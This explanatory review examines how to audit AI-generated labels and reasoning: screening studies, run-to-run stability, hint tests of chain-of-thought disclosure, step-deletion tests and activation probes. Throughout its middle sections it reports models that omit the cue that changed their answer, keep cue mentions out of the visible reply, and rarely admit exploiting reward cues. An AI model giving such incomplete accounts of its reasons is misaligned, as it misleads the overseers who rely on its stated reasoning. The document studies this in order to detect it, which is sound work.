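The observed agreement was 91%, with a kappa of 0.82. Together these imply a chance agreement of 50%, so the result was well above chance. It is less clear whose decisions were compared, because the paper's abstract calls the figure inter-rater agreement, while its results section describes a comparison between the system's output and the reviewers' decisions. The reviewers rated 99% of the explanations for included passages, and 95% of those for excluded passages, as "clear" or "highly clear".

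The accuracy test used 16 papers, all of which belonged in the review. The system classified only eight as meeting all four criteria, so it would have wrongly excluded the other eight. The two simpler methods in the comparison did worse, accepting four papers and two. Because the test included no ineligible papers, it couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly accept one.

Clarity is weak evidence because a rater can judge it without knowing whether the explanation is true. "This passage describes individual patients, not a population" is clear whether or not it is true. Given Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, one would expect a fluent model to receive high ratings for clarity, and here it received them while losing half of the eligible papers.

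Mortezaagha and Rahgozar also ran a stronger check, on whether the judgments were right. They read 636 passages with the accompanying explanations and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 611 (96%). They concede that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness. The high rate is also compatible with the missed papers, because a reader can correctly agree that one passage fails to meet a criterion when another passage in the paper meets it. Review time fell from 20 minutes per paper to less than one, which is too short to look for that other passage.

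### When a second run gives a different label

A stored quotation comes from a single run. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) measured how much labels vary between runs by having 12 models screen 518 papers from two reviews five times each. The study set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero, but rounding and parallel processing can still change the output.

The models scored each paper from 1 to 7 on two inclusion criteria, and a paper needed at least 5 on both to be included. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. These values understate how often a decision could change, because the measure gives partial credit for similar scores. A 4 and a 5 count as 97% agreement (1 − (1/6)²), although a 4 excludes the paper and a 5 may include it.

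Consistent answers weren't always correct. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers every time, but on the larger review it was correct for only 66.8% of papers. Excluding every paper would have been correct for 67.6%.

Hida and colleagues asked for a number and no explanation, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model gives the same reasons when rerun. Windisch and colleagues tested this by comparing the quotations from three repetitions. They divided the number of words that two quotations shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and Claude, but 0.66 for Gemini, whose labels were also the least stable of the three, though still fairly consistent. Gemini could have given the same reason but quoted more or less of the text. If one run quotes ten words and the next quotes the same ten plus five more, the overlap is 0.67. In other cases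 the quotation may have come from a different sentence, and the average doesn't distinguish these cases.

If the label itself reverses between runs, the stored quotation becomes a weaker explanation of the model's decision. Suppose the model excludes the exercise trial on Monday, quoting the age of the participants, and includes it on Tuesday. The label in the file then depends on which run the team kept. The abstract contained the same phrase both times, so the phrase alone did not determine the label, though it may have contributed on Monday. The quotation is still true of the trial, and a reviewer can still use it to justify an exclusion. But it no longer explains well why the model excludes such papers, because the model doesn't exclude them consistently.

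Hida and colleagues recommend automating only the decisions on which all runs agree, spot-checking those, and sending the rest to a person. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead ran a model five times on each record and gave the human reviewers a single suggestion by majority vote. A reviewer who sees only that suggestion can't tell a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one, even though close votes need the most scrutiny.

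Repeated runs can also produce the same label for different reasons. When two human reviewers exclude a paper but select different reasons, Kataoka and colleagues' tool flags the difference so that someone can settle it. Comparing repeated runs in the same way would show which exclusions have a consistent reason as well as a consistent label.

### Reasons for single criteria

Failing one criterion is usually enough to exclude a paper, so two models can reject it for unrelated reasons and still count as agreeing. Huotala and colleagues found that their nine models agreed closely on overall decisions, averaging 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but noticeably less on some individual criteria. They warn that even high agreement is ambiguous, since models with similar training data may make the same mistakes. Most papers in their data were irrelevant, and the models could agree on many easy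 rejections while missing nearly half of the relevant papers.

A model can also contradict itself. If it writes the overall decision before it judges the individual criteria, it may exclude a paper and then find that the paper meets every requirement. Huotala and colleagues removed this possibility by having eight newer models judge only the criteria, and then calculating the decision with a fixed rule such as:

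include = (IC1 and IC2 and IC3) and not (EC1 or EC2)

IC stands for inclusion criterion and EC for exclusion criterion. Under such a rule, one wrong judgment on any criterion is enough to exclude a paper, and the risk grows with the number of criteria. On a sample of 1,726 papers, the rule was followed by slightly lower performance, with the models missing about ten more relevant papers on average, out of roughly 360. The prompt had also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

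The recorded judgments determine the label, so a reviewer who disputes an exclusion can see which criterion caused it, correct that judgment and recalculate the result. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review that used two Llama models for screening, also reports that judging criteria separately makes the process easier to audit. The models found only 67.5% and 80% of the eligible papers in a hand-labelled sample, so people remained in charge of disagreements and uncertain cases. Because the model still makes each judgment on a criterion, a quotation attached to that judgment needs the same scrutiny as one attached to the overall label.

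## Whether models disclose what changed their answer

In the invented example of the home exercise trial, the word "pilot" led the model to exclude the trial, but the model's stated reason didn't mention it. An auditor who has only the record can't find an influence like that, because she doesn't know what to look for. Researchers therefore add a cue to the prompt themselves, identify the answers it changed, and check whether the model's text mentions it. This hint test measures one part of completeness, which is whether an explanation includes a factor that the researchers know changed the answer.

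### One question, asked twice

A multiple-choice question about exploding stars might read, "A supernova's spectrum shows no hydrogen but strong silicon absorption. Which type is it? (A) Ia, (B) Ib, (C) Ic, (D) II." The right answer is A. The test has four steps.

1. The researchers ask the question as it stands, and the model answers A.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as "An astronomy professor believes the answer is C."
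3. They keep the case only if the model switches to the answer in the cue. If it stays with A or moves to B, they drop the case.
4. They read the trace from the second run and record whether it mentions the professor.

Suppose the model switches to C and the trace reads: "No hydrogen rules out type II. The question mentions no helium, which rules out Ib. Silicon also appears in type Ic, so the answer is C." It sounds like astronomy, and silicon does appear weakly in some type Ic spectra. The professor is missing, so the case counts as undisclosed. Over many questions:

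disclosure rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

The third step matters because leaving out a cue the model ignored is not an important omission. But comparing one run with the cue to one without it can't prove that the cue caused a particular switch, since models sometimes change their answers between identical runs. If a model switches at random to one of the other three options, it will pick the cued one a third of the time. The cue had no influence in those cases, but the test may still count its absence from the trace as an omission.

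### From 2023 to the open models of 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by putting the correct answers in the worked examples in a predictable position. These biases changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

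In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When such training led models to exploit cues for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

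*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young used 498 questions, 300 from a broad set of exam questions and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Five of the six cues were text, and the sixth moved the cued answer to the top of the list. The text cues changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified 69.7% of the traces from those runs as disclosing the cue. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

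The kind of cue mattered a good deal:

| What the cue told the model | Switched answers | Disclosed in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

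The models disclosed two cues least, a colleague's opinion and an earlier label. A research group may well include either one in a prompt, though it is unlikely to include a stolen answer key.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1, the model for which Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39%, and got 74.8%. Young gives three likely reasons for the higher rate: the new cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. These are all differences between the tests or between versions of the model, so the difference between 39% and 70% shouldn't be read as progress.

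### In the trace but not in the answer

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 answers that followed a cue and searched both the trace and the answer text shown to the user for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "metadata".

| | Cue words in the answer | No cue words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue words in the trace | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No cue words in the trace | 0.5% | 11.8% |

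In more than half of the cases, the trace mentioned a cue that the answer left out. This varied widely by model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used cue words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. DeepSeek-R1 usually repeated in the answer what it had written in the trace.

The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. The word lists include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long physics trace for unrelated reasons. Answers are much shorter, so they have fewer chances to match. Young suggests that training which rewards only the final answer may teach models to leave suspicious-looking remarks out of the visible part of the response, but the difference in length could also explain some of the gap.

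A laboratory that saves the answer but discards the trace loses most of the disclosures. Even with the trace saved, roughly one case in eight had no cue word in either text.

### GPT-5.2, Claude and other commercial models

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports hint tests run in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

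These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because they count every trial, including those in which the cue had no effect. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product and didn't mention a tag in the question that marked another option as verified. An auditor might want to know the tag was there, but it didn't decide the answer. Models acknowledged the cue in 899 (70%) of the 1,281 answers that matched one. That figure isn't directly comparable either, because it pools all of Mehta's prompts, and about a third of the trials included an instruction to look for hints.

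Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed any hints. After the ordinary prompt, the models said yes in 99.4% of trials, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the cue out. The evidence can't support this conclusion, because the original question was still in the conversation and a model could have first noticed the cue when asked about hints. Mehta concedes that the follow-up question may have produced the yes answers.

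Telling the model to report any hints raised acknowledgement to 100% in Mehta's main experiment. In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with this instruction, and the share of answers that followed the misleading cue rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions differed between conditions, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Mehta also reports that 68.2% of replies to questions with no cue mentioned one. This may be too high, because the software looked for words like "hint" and "notice", so it would also have counted "I notice no hints here", and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

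Anthropic describes the verbalised reasoning of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a good reflection of the model's subsequent behaviour. This is different from disclosing what changed an answer, because a trace can match exactly what a model does next and still omit the cue that led to it.

### A valid argument with the deciding fact left out

Most hint tests use cues that point to wrong answers, so a careful reader has a chance of spotting the error. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie made the cue point to the right answer and presented it as the user's own guess. They gave six open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions on school science, arithmetic and general facts. For each model, they sampled 30 answers that changed from wrong to right, and the first author read all 180 explanations.

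Depending on the model, 90% to 100% of the explanations omitted the guess, and 36% to 59% of those still gave a logically valid route to the answer. These percentages work out to 173 of the 180 explanations omitting the guess, 87 of which were valid.

Those 87 are the hardest case for an auditor. She can catch a wrong label by comparing it with a reference, a false claim by checking the material, and a bad inference by reading closely. Here the label is right and the argument holds. If the model had first classified the supernova as type Ic, then changed to Ia after a colleague guessed Ia, the trace might read, "No hydrogen rules out type II, and strong silicon points to Ia." An astronomer would write the same thing. The only fault is that the trace doesn't mention the colleague's guess, and nothing in the text reveals the omission.

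The omission matters even though the label is right. If the model followed the guess, it may follow the next guess too, and that one may be wrong. Meanwhile, the colleague will probably take the model's agreement as independent support. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the colleague and the model are each right 80% of the time when working alone. If they work independently and agree, the probability that they are right is:

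0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If the model copied the guess, its agreement adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.80. The same valid trace could accompany either case.

Richards and colleagues claim only that such explanations exist, and evidence from one annotator and six small models wouldn't support a much stronger claim. Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. On the arithmetic questions, the cue raised accuracy by less than three percentage points for two of the models. If a model happened to solve a problem on the second attempt, a valid derivation may be how it reached the answer.

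They nonetheless go further, calling traces "structurally post-hoc", and would rather rely on records of actions a system has carried out. But they never altered the written steps to see whether the answer depended on them, so their results can't show that the steps came after the decision.

### A cue can act through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A trace that omits a cue is incomplete, but what it does include may still be faithful. In the supernova example, the professor's opinion might have steered the model towards the sentence about silicon in type Ic, and that sentence might then have led to the answer C. The trace would then contain a real cause of the answer but leave out the professor's opinion.

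They tested this by separating the cue from the trace that it had produced. They put the original question, without the cue, together with the trace written under the cue, and measured how probable the cued answer became:

indirect effect = p(cued answer | plain question, trace written with the cue) − p(cued answer | plain question, trace written without it)

The direct effect is the reverse, with the cue in the question and the trace written without it. When the cue invoked a Stanford professor, traces that didn't mention it still had an indirect effect above zero for three small models on all three question sets. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect. Some of this may be trivial, since a trace that argues for C will make C more likely regardless of why the model wrote it. Still, the reasoning steps did affect the answer. Results were less consistent for Qwen-3-32B, a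 larger reasoning model, whose traces made the cued answer less likely under a metadata cue.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models might disclose more if they had more attempts. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the cue. With *n* switched answers, of which *c* disclose it:

chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

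C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor cue, the chance reached nearly 0.9 at 16 traces for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Sampling more traces made little difference when the cue was metadata tags or black squares marking the suggested option.

Random disclosure would also produce the rise seen with repeated sampling, although Zaman and Srivastava argue that it wouldn't and take the rise as a sign that single traces were merely incomplete. A model that mentioned the cue in a random 13% of its runs would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 runs. The study's automated judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Its false alarms also accumulate over repeated samples. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other analyses on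 traces containing no cue words and reached the same conclusions, but the resampling result depends directly on the judge.

The contrast between cues suggests that rerunning a model might expose the influence of a person's opinion but would probably miss the influence of a tag or a mark, at least in small models.

Omitting a cue doesn't make the written steps irrelevant, but that doesn't help an auditor much. She has only one trace on file, and if a colleague's guess changed the label, she needs to know about the guess even if every step that followed it was genuine.

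### Three counts of the same traces

The disclosure rate also depends on what counts as a disclosure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) uses three methods to classify the 10,276 traces from the 12 open models. The first searches for 38 word patterns. The second adds a panel of three language models, which vote on the traces that the search missed. The third asks Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the cue served as a reason for the answer. The last column is calculated from Sonnet 4's rates.

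| | Switched answers | Pattern search | Search plus panel | Sonnet 4 | Undisclosed, by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% | 91 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% | 189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% | 301 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% | 415 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% | 369 |
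| All 12 models | 10,276 | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% | 3,115 |

The models' rankings also depend on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method and seventh by the third, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The method could therefore affect which model someone picks for its openness about what changed its answer.

Most of the disagreement is over the professor cue and the supposed earlier answer. For the professor cue, the second method found disclosure in 97.3% of traces and Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. The second method alone found disclosure in 883 cases, and Sonnet 4 alone in two. Kappa was 0.06, meaning almost no agreement beyond chance.

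The results probably differ because a pattern search detects any mention of the cue, while a stricter judge checks whether the reasoning depends on it. For example, a trace might begin "The professor thinks C, but let me work it out" and then argue for C without using the professor's opinion. If the model had answered A without the cue, its claim to have worked out C independently is misleading, even though the trace mentions the professor.

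The better count depends on what the record is for. An auditor who wants a warning needs only a mention, because she can remove the professor from the question and run it again, but one who wants a trustworthy statement of reasons needs the stricter count. Even the stricter count is an approximation, because the judge sees only the text. Young checked the three methods only against one another, not against hand-labelled traces, and the panel saw only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later acknowledgement.

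The disclosure rate alone is also an incomplete guide to risk, whichever judge is used to measure it. By Sonnet 4's judgments, Qwen3.5-27B disclosed cues at a far higher rate than Seed-1.6-Flash, but it had more undisclosed switches (415 versus 369) because the cues changed its answers about twice as often.

### File names, batch numbers and a colleague's guess

None of these rates can be applied to a laboratory's own labels, because the experimenters chose cues strong enough to change answers, kept only the cases in which the answer changed, and mostly used exam questions. Richards and colleagues state that nobody can yet estimate how often such omissions occur on questions without a planted cue. The same limit applies to the hint tests on medical questions covered in a later section.

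The tests can suggest where to look. Scientific data comes with plenty of incidental text, and some of it resembles the planted cues. The following are possibilities to test, since the experiments above don't show that they affect scientific labels.

| Possible cue | Why it might change a label | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A file or folder name, such as "tumour_014" | It may contain the class | Swap names between items |
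| A batch identifier | Samples in one batch often share a class | Exchange identifiers between batches |
| A colleague's guess in the notes | It resembles the professor cue | Replace it with a different guess, then delete it |
| A label from an earlier run | It resembles the cue about an earlier conversation | Start a new conversation without it |
| The order of the worked examples | It resembles the positional patterns of 2023 | Shuffle the examples |

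Many of the cues that could change a classification reach the model through software, for instance when it opens a file or retrieves a sample's notes, and this may make disclosure less likely. The closest evidence comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, on questions such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees. They placed a cue revealing the user's leanings either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in material returned by a software tool. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

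Gema and colleagues counted a disclosure only if the trace stated an intention to tailor the answer. All 15 models disclosed less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when it came as raw material. The drop from message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also calculated how much influence went unreported overall:

undisclosed influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

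Tool cues had little undisclosed influence on OLMo, despite its poor disclosure, because it seldom followed them. On every model, though, undisclosed influence was 3 to 21 points higher for tool cues than for cues in the message.

Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably narrow the gap in undisclosed influence between cues in the message and cues from the tool. The gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that undisclosed influence rose for cues in the message.

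A model may treat a batch number differently from a cue such as a user's politics, and a laboratory can test this with its own material. It would first run the same items twice without changes to see how many labels switch anyway, then swap the file names, count the switches again, and read the traces for the labels that changed. Those traces are of little use unless the second count is clearly higher than the first. There will probably be few of them. If 5% of 400 labels switch, there are 20 traces to read, and even if none of them mentions the file name, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

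Removing file names before classification takes less work than checking the reasoning trace for their influence, and it works whether or not the model would have disclosed that influence. A colleague's guess is just as easy to withhold until the model has answered. A batch effect is harder to remove because it can also appear in the data themselves, for example as a slight difference in staining or exposure.

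## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A hint test can show that a model left a decisive cue out of its trace, but not whether the steps it did write affected the label. To test that, researchers alter the trace and check whether the label changes. Lanham and colleagues ran several early tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), on models that are now several generations old.

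### Four ways to alter a trace

Suppose an ecologist shows a model a photograph of an insect and asks whether it is a bee or a hoverfly, a fly that resembles a bee. The model writes four steps and then answers "hoverfly".

1. The insect has one pair of wings.
2. Its antennae are short and stubby.
3. Its eyes cover most of its head.
4. Its body has yellow and black stripes.

Bees have two pairs of wings, longer antennae and smaller eyes, so the first three steps point to a hoverfly. The stripes fit either insect equally well.

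The ecologist could stop the trace early, say after the first step, and make the model answer at once. If it already answers "hoverfly", it didn't need the remaining steps. She could also delete a single step, or insert an error by changing "one pair of wings" to "two pairs" and see whether the model switches to "bee". In each case, a different label is evidence that the model used the text.

Paraphrasing a step, by contrast, shouldn't change the label, because the meaning stays the same. If she rewrites the first step as "there are only two wings" and the label changes, the model was relying on something about the wording that a reader wouldn't notice.

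An altered trace is text the model didn't write. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a paraphrased step may be unlike anything in the model's training, which can make the model behave unreliably for reasons unrelated to the step.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A step is necessary if the label changes when a tester removes the step. It is sufficient if the step alone yields the original label. For a whole trace:

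necessity = steps whose removal changes the label ÷ all steps

sufficiency = steps that alone yield the original label ÷ all steps

Here are invented results for two models that wrote the same four steps about the insect. The photograph stays in the prompt throughout.

| Steps in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | hoverfly | hoverfly |
| Any three | hoverfly | hoverfly |
| Only step 1, only step 2 or only step 3 | hoverfly | hoverfly |
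| Only step 4 | bee | hoverfly |
| None | bee | hoverfly |

Model A calls the insect a bee when it has only the photograph, so its label depended on the trace. Model B recognised the insect from the photograph and gave the same label with or without the text. Necessity is 0 out of 4 for both models. For model A, deleting one step made no difference because at least two others still supported "hoverfly". Sufficiency is 75% for model A and 100% for model B. Together, these scores make it look as if neither model needed its steps. They leave out the run with no steps, which separates the two models most clearly.

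Redundancy can also exist inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe models that reach an answer by several internal routes at once, so that if a tester blocks one, another can take over. They also cite a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after a tester deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", and they conclude that the model had not relied on that step. Their own account of redundancy makes this conclusion too strong, because the model may have used the step when it was present and reached the answer by another route once it was deleted.

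### Ten models with a step missing

In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried the deletion test on ten models, with up to 500 examples for each of four tasks. The models decided whether a review was positive or negative, sorted news by topic, answered medical exam questions and solved school maths problems. Basu and Chakraborty split each trace into sentences, deleted them one at a time, showed the model each one alone, and shuffled them three times. The table gives necessity and then sufficiency for the six models with the fullest results.

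| | Sentiment | Topic | Medical | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1%, 98.2% | 14.2%, 61.5% | 0.1%, 95.1% | 8.8%, 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8%, 91.4% | 3.5%, 69.9% | 1.7%, 88.9% | 4.8%, 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8%, 96.7% | 2.4%, 55.7% | 4.0%, 78.9% | 3.6%, 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3%, 98.9% | 1.0%, 53.1% | 1.2%, 92.5% | 10.9%, 88.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5%, 79.5% | 38.6%, 41.1% | not tested | 1.4%, 90.9% |
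| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1%, 60.7% | 76.2%, 23.8% (42 items) | not tested | 28.4%, 70.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when necessity is at most 30% and sufficiency is above 50%. By that rule, most models' reasoning was decorative on most tasks. The exceptions in the table are MiniMax on sentiment and topic, and Kimi on topic.

The medical results are the most persuasive. In one example, GPT-5.4 chose option D, which described how the drug cisplatin works, and chose it again when shown any one of the five sentences in its reasoning trace. A sentence about cisplatin and hearing loss can't indicate which letter is correct, so the prompt must still have included the question and its options. The model could simply have answered the question again, so it probably didn't need the trace, but the single sentence may also have contributed nothing.

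For topic classification, "decorative" seems the wrong word for DeepSeek's trace. Deleting one sentence changed the label in only 2.4% of cases, but leaving only one sentence changed it in about 44%, which shouldn't have happened if the trace had no effect. The label probably depended on several sentences together, and their content overlapped, as in the first three steps about the insect.

In reply to the redundancy objection, Basu and Chakraborty argue that a model which can recover its answer from any single sentence isn't combining information. This argument is reasonable when sufficiency is near 100%, but much less so at 56%. They acknowledge that their figures for decorative reasoning may be upper bounds.

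The exceptions are doubtful for a different reason. MiniMax was right on 31% of the topics for which it wrote a testable trace, little better than guessing among four options. Kimi was right on 67%, while the four models at the top of the table scored between 77% and 86%. An unreliable model may change its answer whenever anything in the prompt changes. Asked about a review that read "very, very slow", MiniMax answered "negative", but it switched to "positive" when a sentence about the words "very, very" was removed. It also answered "positive" when shown only a sentence that described the tone as frustrated. Basu and Chakraborty treat these changes as genuine use of the steps, but instability could equally explain them.

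Two more runs per example, one with an empty trace and one with the complete trace put back unaltered, would have settled much of this. The first would show what the model can do without its text, and the second would show how often the answer changes even when the trace does not. The protocol has 2*n* + 3 runs for a trace of *n* sentences but includes neither of these. Many traces also contain a sentence that more or less states the conclusion, such as "The review expresses dissatisfaction with the subject". While that sentence remains, deleting any other is unlikely to change the answer.

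In maths, small models often needed their written steps. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had an average necessity of 55%. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs, and she uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each. Without the subtraction step, the smallest model answered that she earns $32, the price of all 16 eggs. Claude still gave the correct answer, $18, when either of its two steps was missing, because it could do the whole sum without them.

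GPT-OSS-120B wrote fewer than two steps for 62% of the medical questions, often just a letter, so those answers had no trace to test. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that such short answers may be the most honest sign that a model doesn't need to reason in writing.

### Putting an error into the trace

Inserting an error is less ambiguous than deleting a step, because a model that follows the altered step should give a particular wrong answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) studies a simple case, using very small models trained from scratch on sums with one intermediate step. The arithmetic wraps round at 97, so −1 becomes 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write 18 − 19 and then 96. If a tester changes the 18 to 30, a model that uses the written step will answer 11, while one that works from the original sum will still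 answer 96.

Models trained on clean examples used the step. When Wang and colleagues put random errors into the intermediate steps of the training examples, the models kept using the step up to a threshold of errors, then began to skip it. They think that training favours the step because subtracting once is simpler than multiplying and subtracting, until the errors make the step too unreliable. Larger models might learn to bypass their own steps in the same way, but results from a three-layer network that does one kind of sum are weak evidence about GPT-5.

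In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning traces of eleven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model solved 30 problems, and Saffarini tested each trace with four kinds of error, one at a time, for 1,320 trials. In each trial, the model was asked to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. Saffarini scored 56.1% of the trials as faithful, with 67–69% for the newest models and 35–42% for the smallest.

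This seems to contradict the maths results, in which small models depended on their steps the most, because the two experiments measure different things. Saffarini's prompt instructs the model to give an answer that follows the corrupted reasoning, so a high score shows that a model can follow written steps on request. A strong model can do this well and still ignore its steps without that instruction. When Li and colleagues corrupted the chemical groups in Chem-R's traces without such an instruction, few of its answers changed.

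In another part of the experiment, Saffarini asked the models whether a corrupted trace contained an error. They detected it in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. With a rigid "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, apparent detection rose above 95%, but only because the template reduced the task to matching text. An auditor who asks a model to check its own trace could therefore get a misleadingly high detection rate from a badly designed prompt.

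### Signs of a settled answer inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can also look for the answer in its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each token. Basu and Chakraborty write that none of their ten models has public weights, but GPT-OSS-120B does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Theater*.

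The study compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from an unfinished trace. The first used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, to predict which of the four options the model would choose. The second, forced answering, cut off the trace and made the model answer immediately. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had settled on. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the model is writing as though it had not yet settled on an answer.

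That happened mainly on easier questions. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, but reading the text revealed the answer only later. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe assigned one option a probability above 90% from the first step. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

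Boppana and colleagues express the gap as the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improve along the trace, where 0 means both improve at the same rate.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

For DeepSeek-R1 the gap nearly disappears on the hard questions, but for GPT-OSS about half of it remains, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the text keeps pace with the model. Even DeepSeek-R1 wrote many tokens it could have skipped. Boppana and colleagues stopped it once the probe's confidence was high enough and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

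"Theater" is a harsh name for all of this. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check it against the alternatives, and the check is real even if it rarely changes the answer. Boppana and colleagues found some support for this reading in DeepSeek-R1, which backtracked or reconsidered about twice as often per step when the probe was less certain (0.045 against 0.020). But the abstract claims that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts, which is much stronger than a twofold difference supports.

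Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso also report, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before the trace begins. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal signs of a settled answer matched its appearance in the text on only 61.9% of steps. However, a probe that finds information about the answer inside a model does not necessarily show that the model uses that information to produce the label.

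Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure use more directly by blocking the model's access to part of its context. They ask whether the trace is enough for an outside model to predict the answer (sufficiency), whether the prompt adds anything once the trace is known (completeness), and whether the answer depends on the trace (necessity). This sufficiency is a virtue of the whole trace, whereas Basu and Chakraborty treat it as a warning sign when single sentences have it. One of the necessity measures is:

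necessity = D( p(answer | prompt, trace) ‖ p(answer | prompt) )

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If blocking the trace leaves the probabilities of the answers unchanged, the result is 0.

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on GPQA questions in which a hint had changed the answer. Four models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its traces, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most of the measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure described above ranked the DeepSeek model higher.

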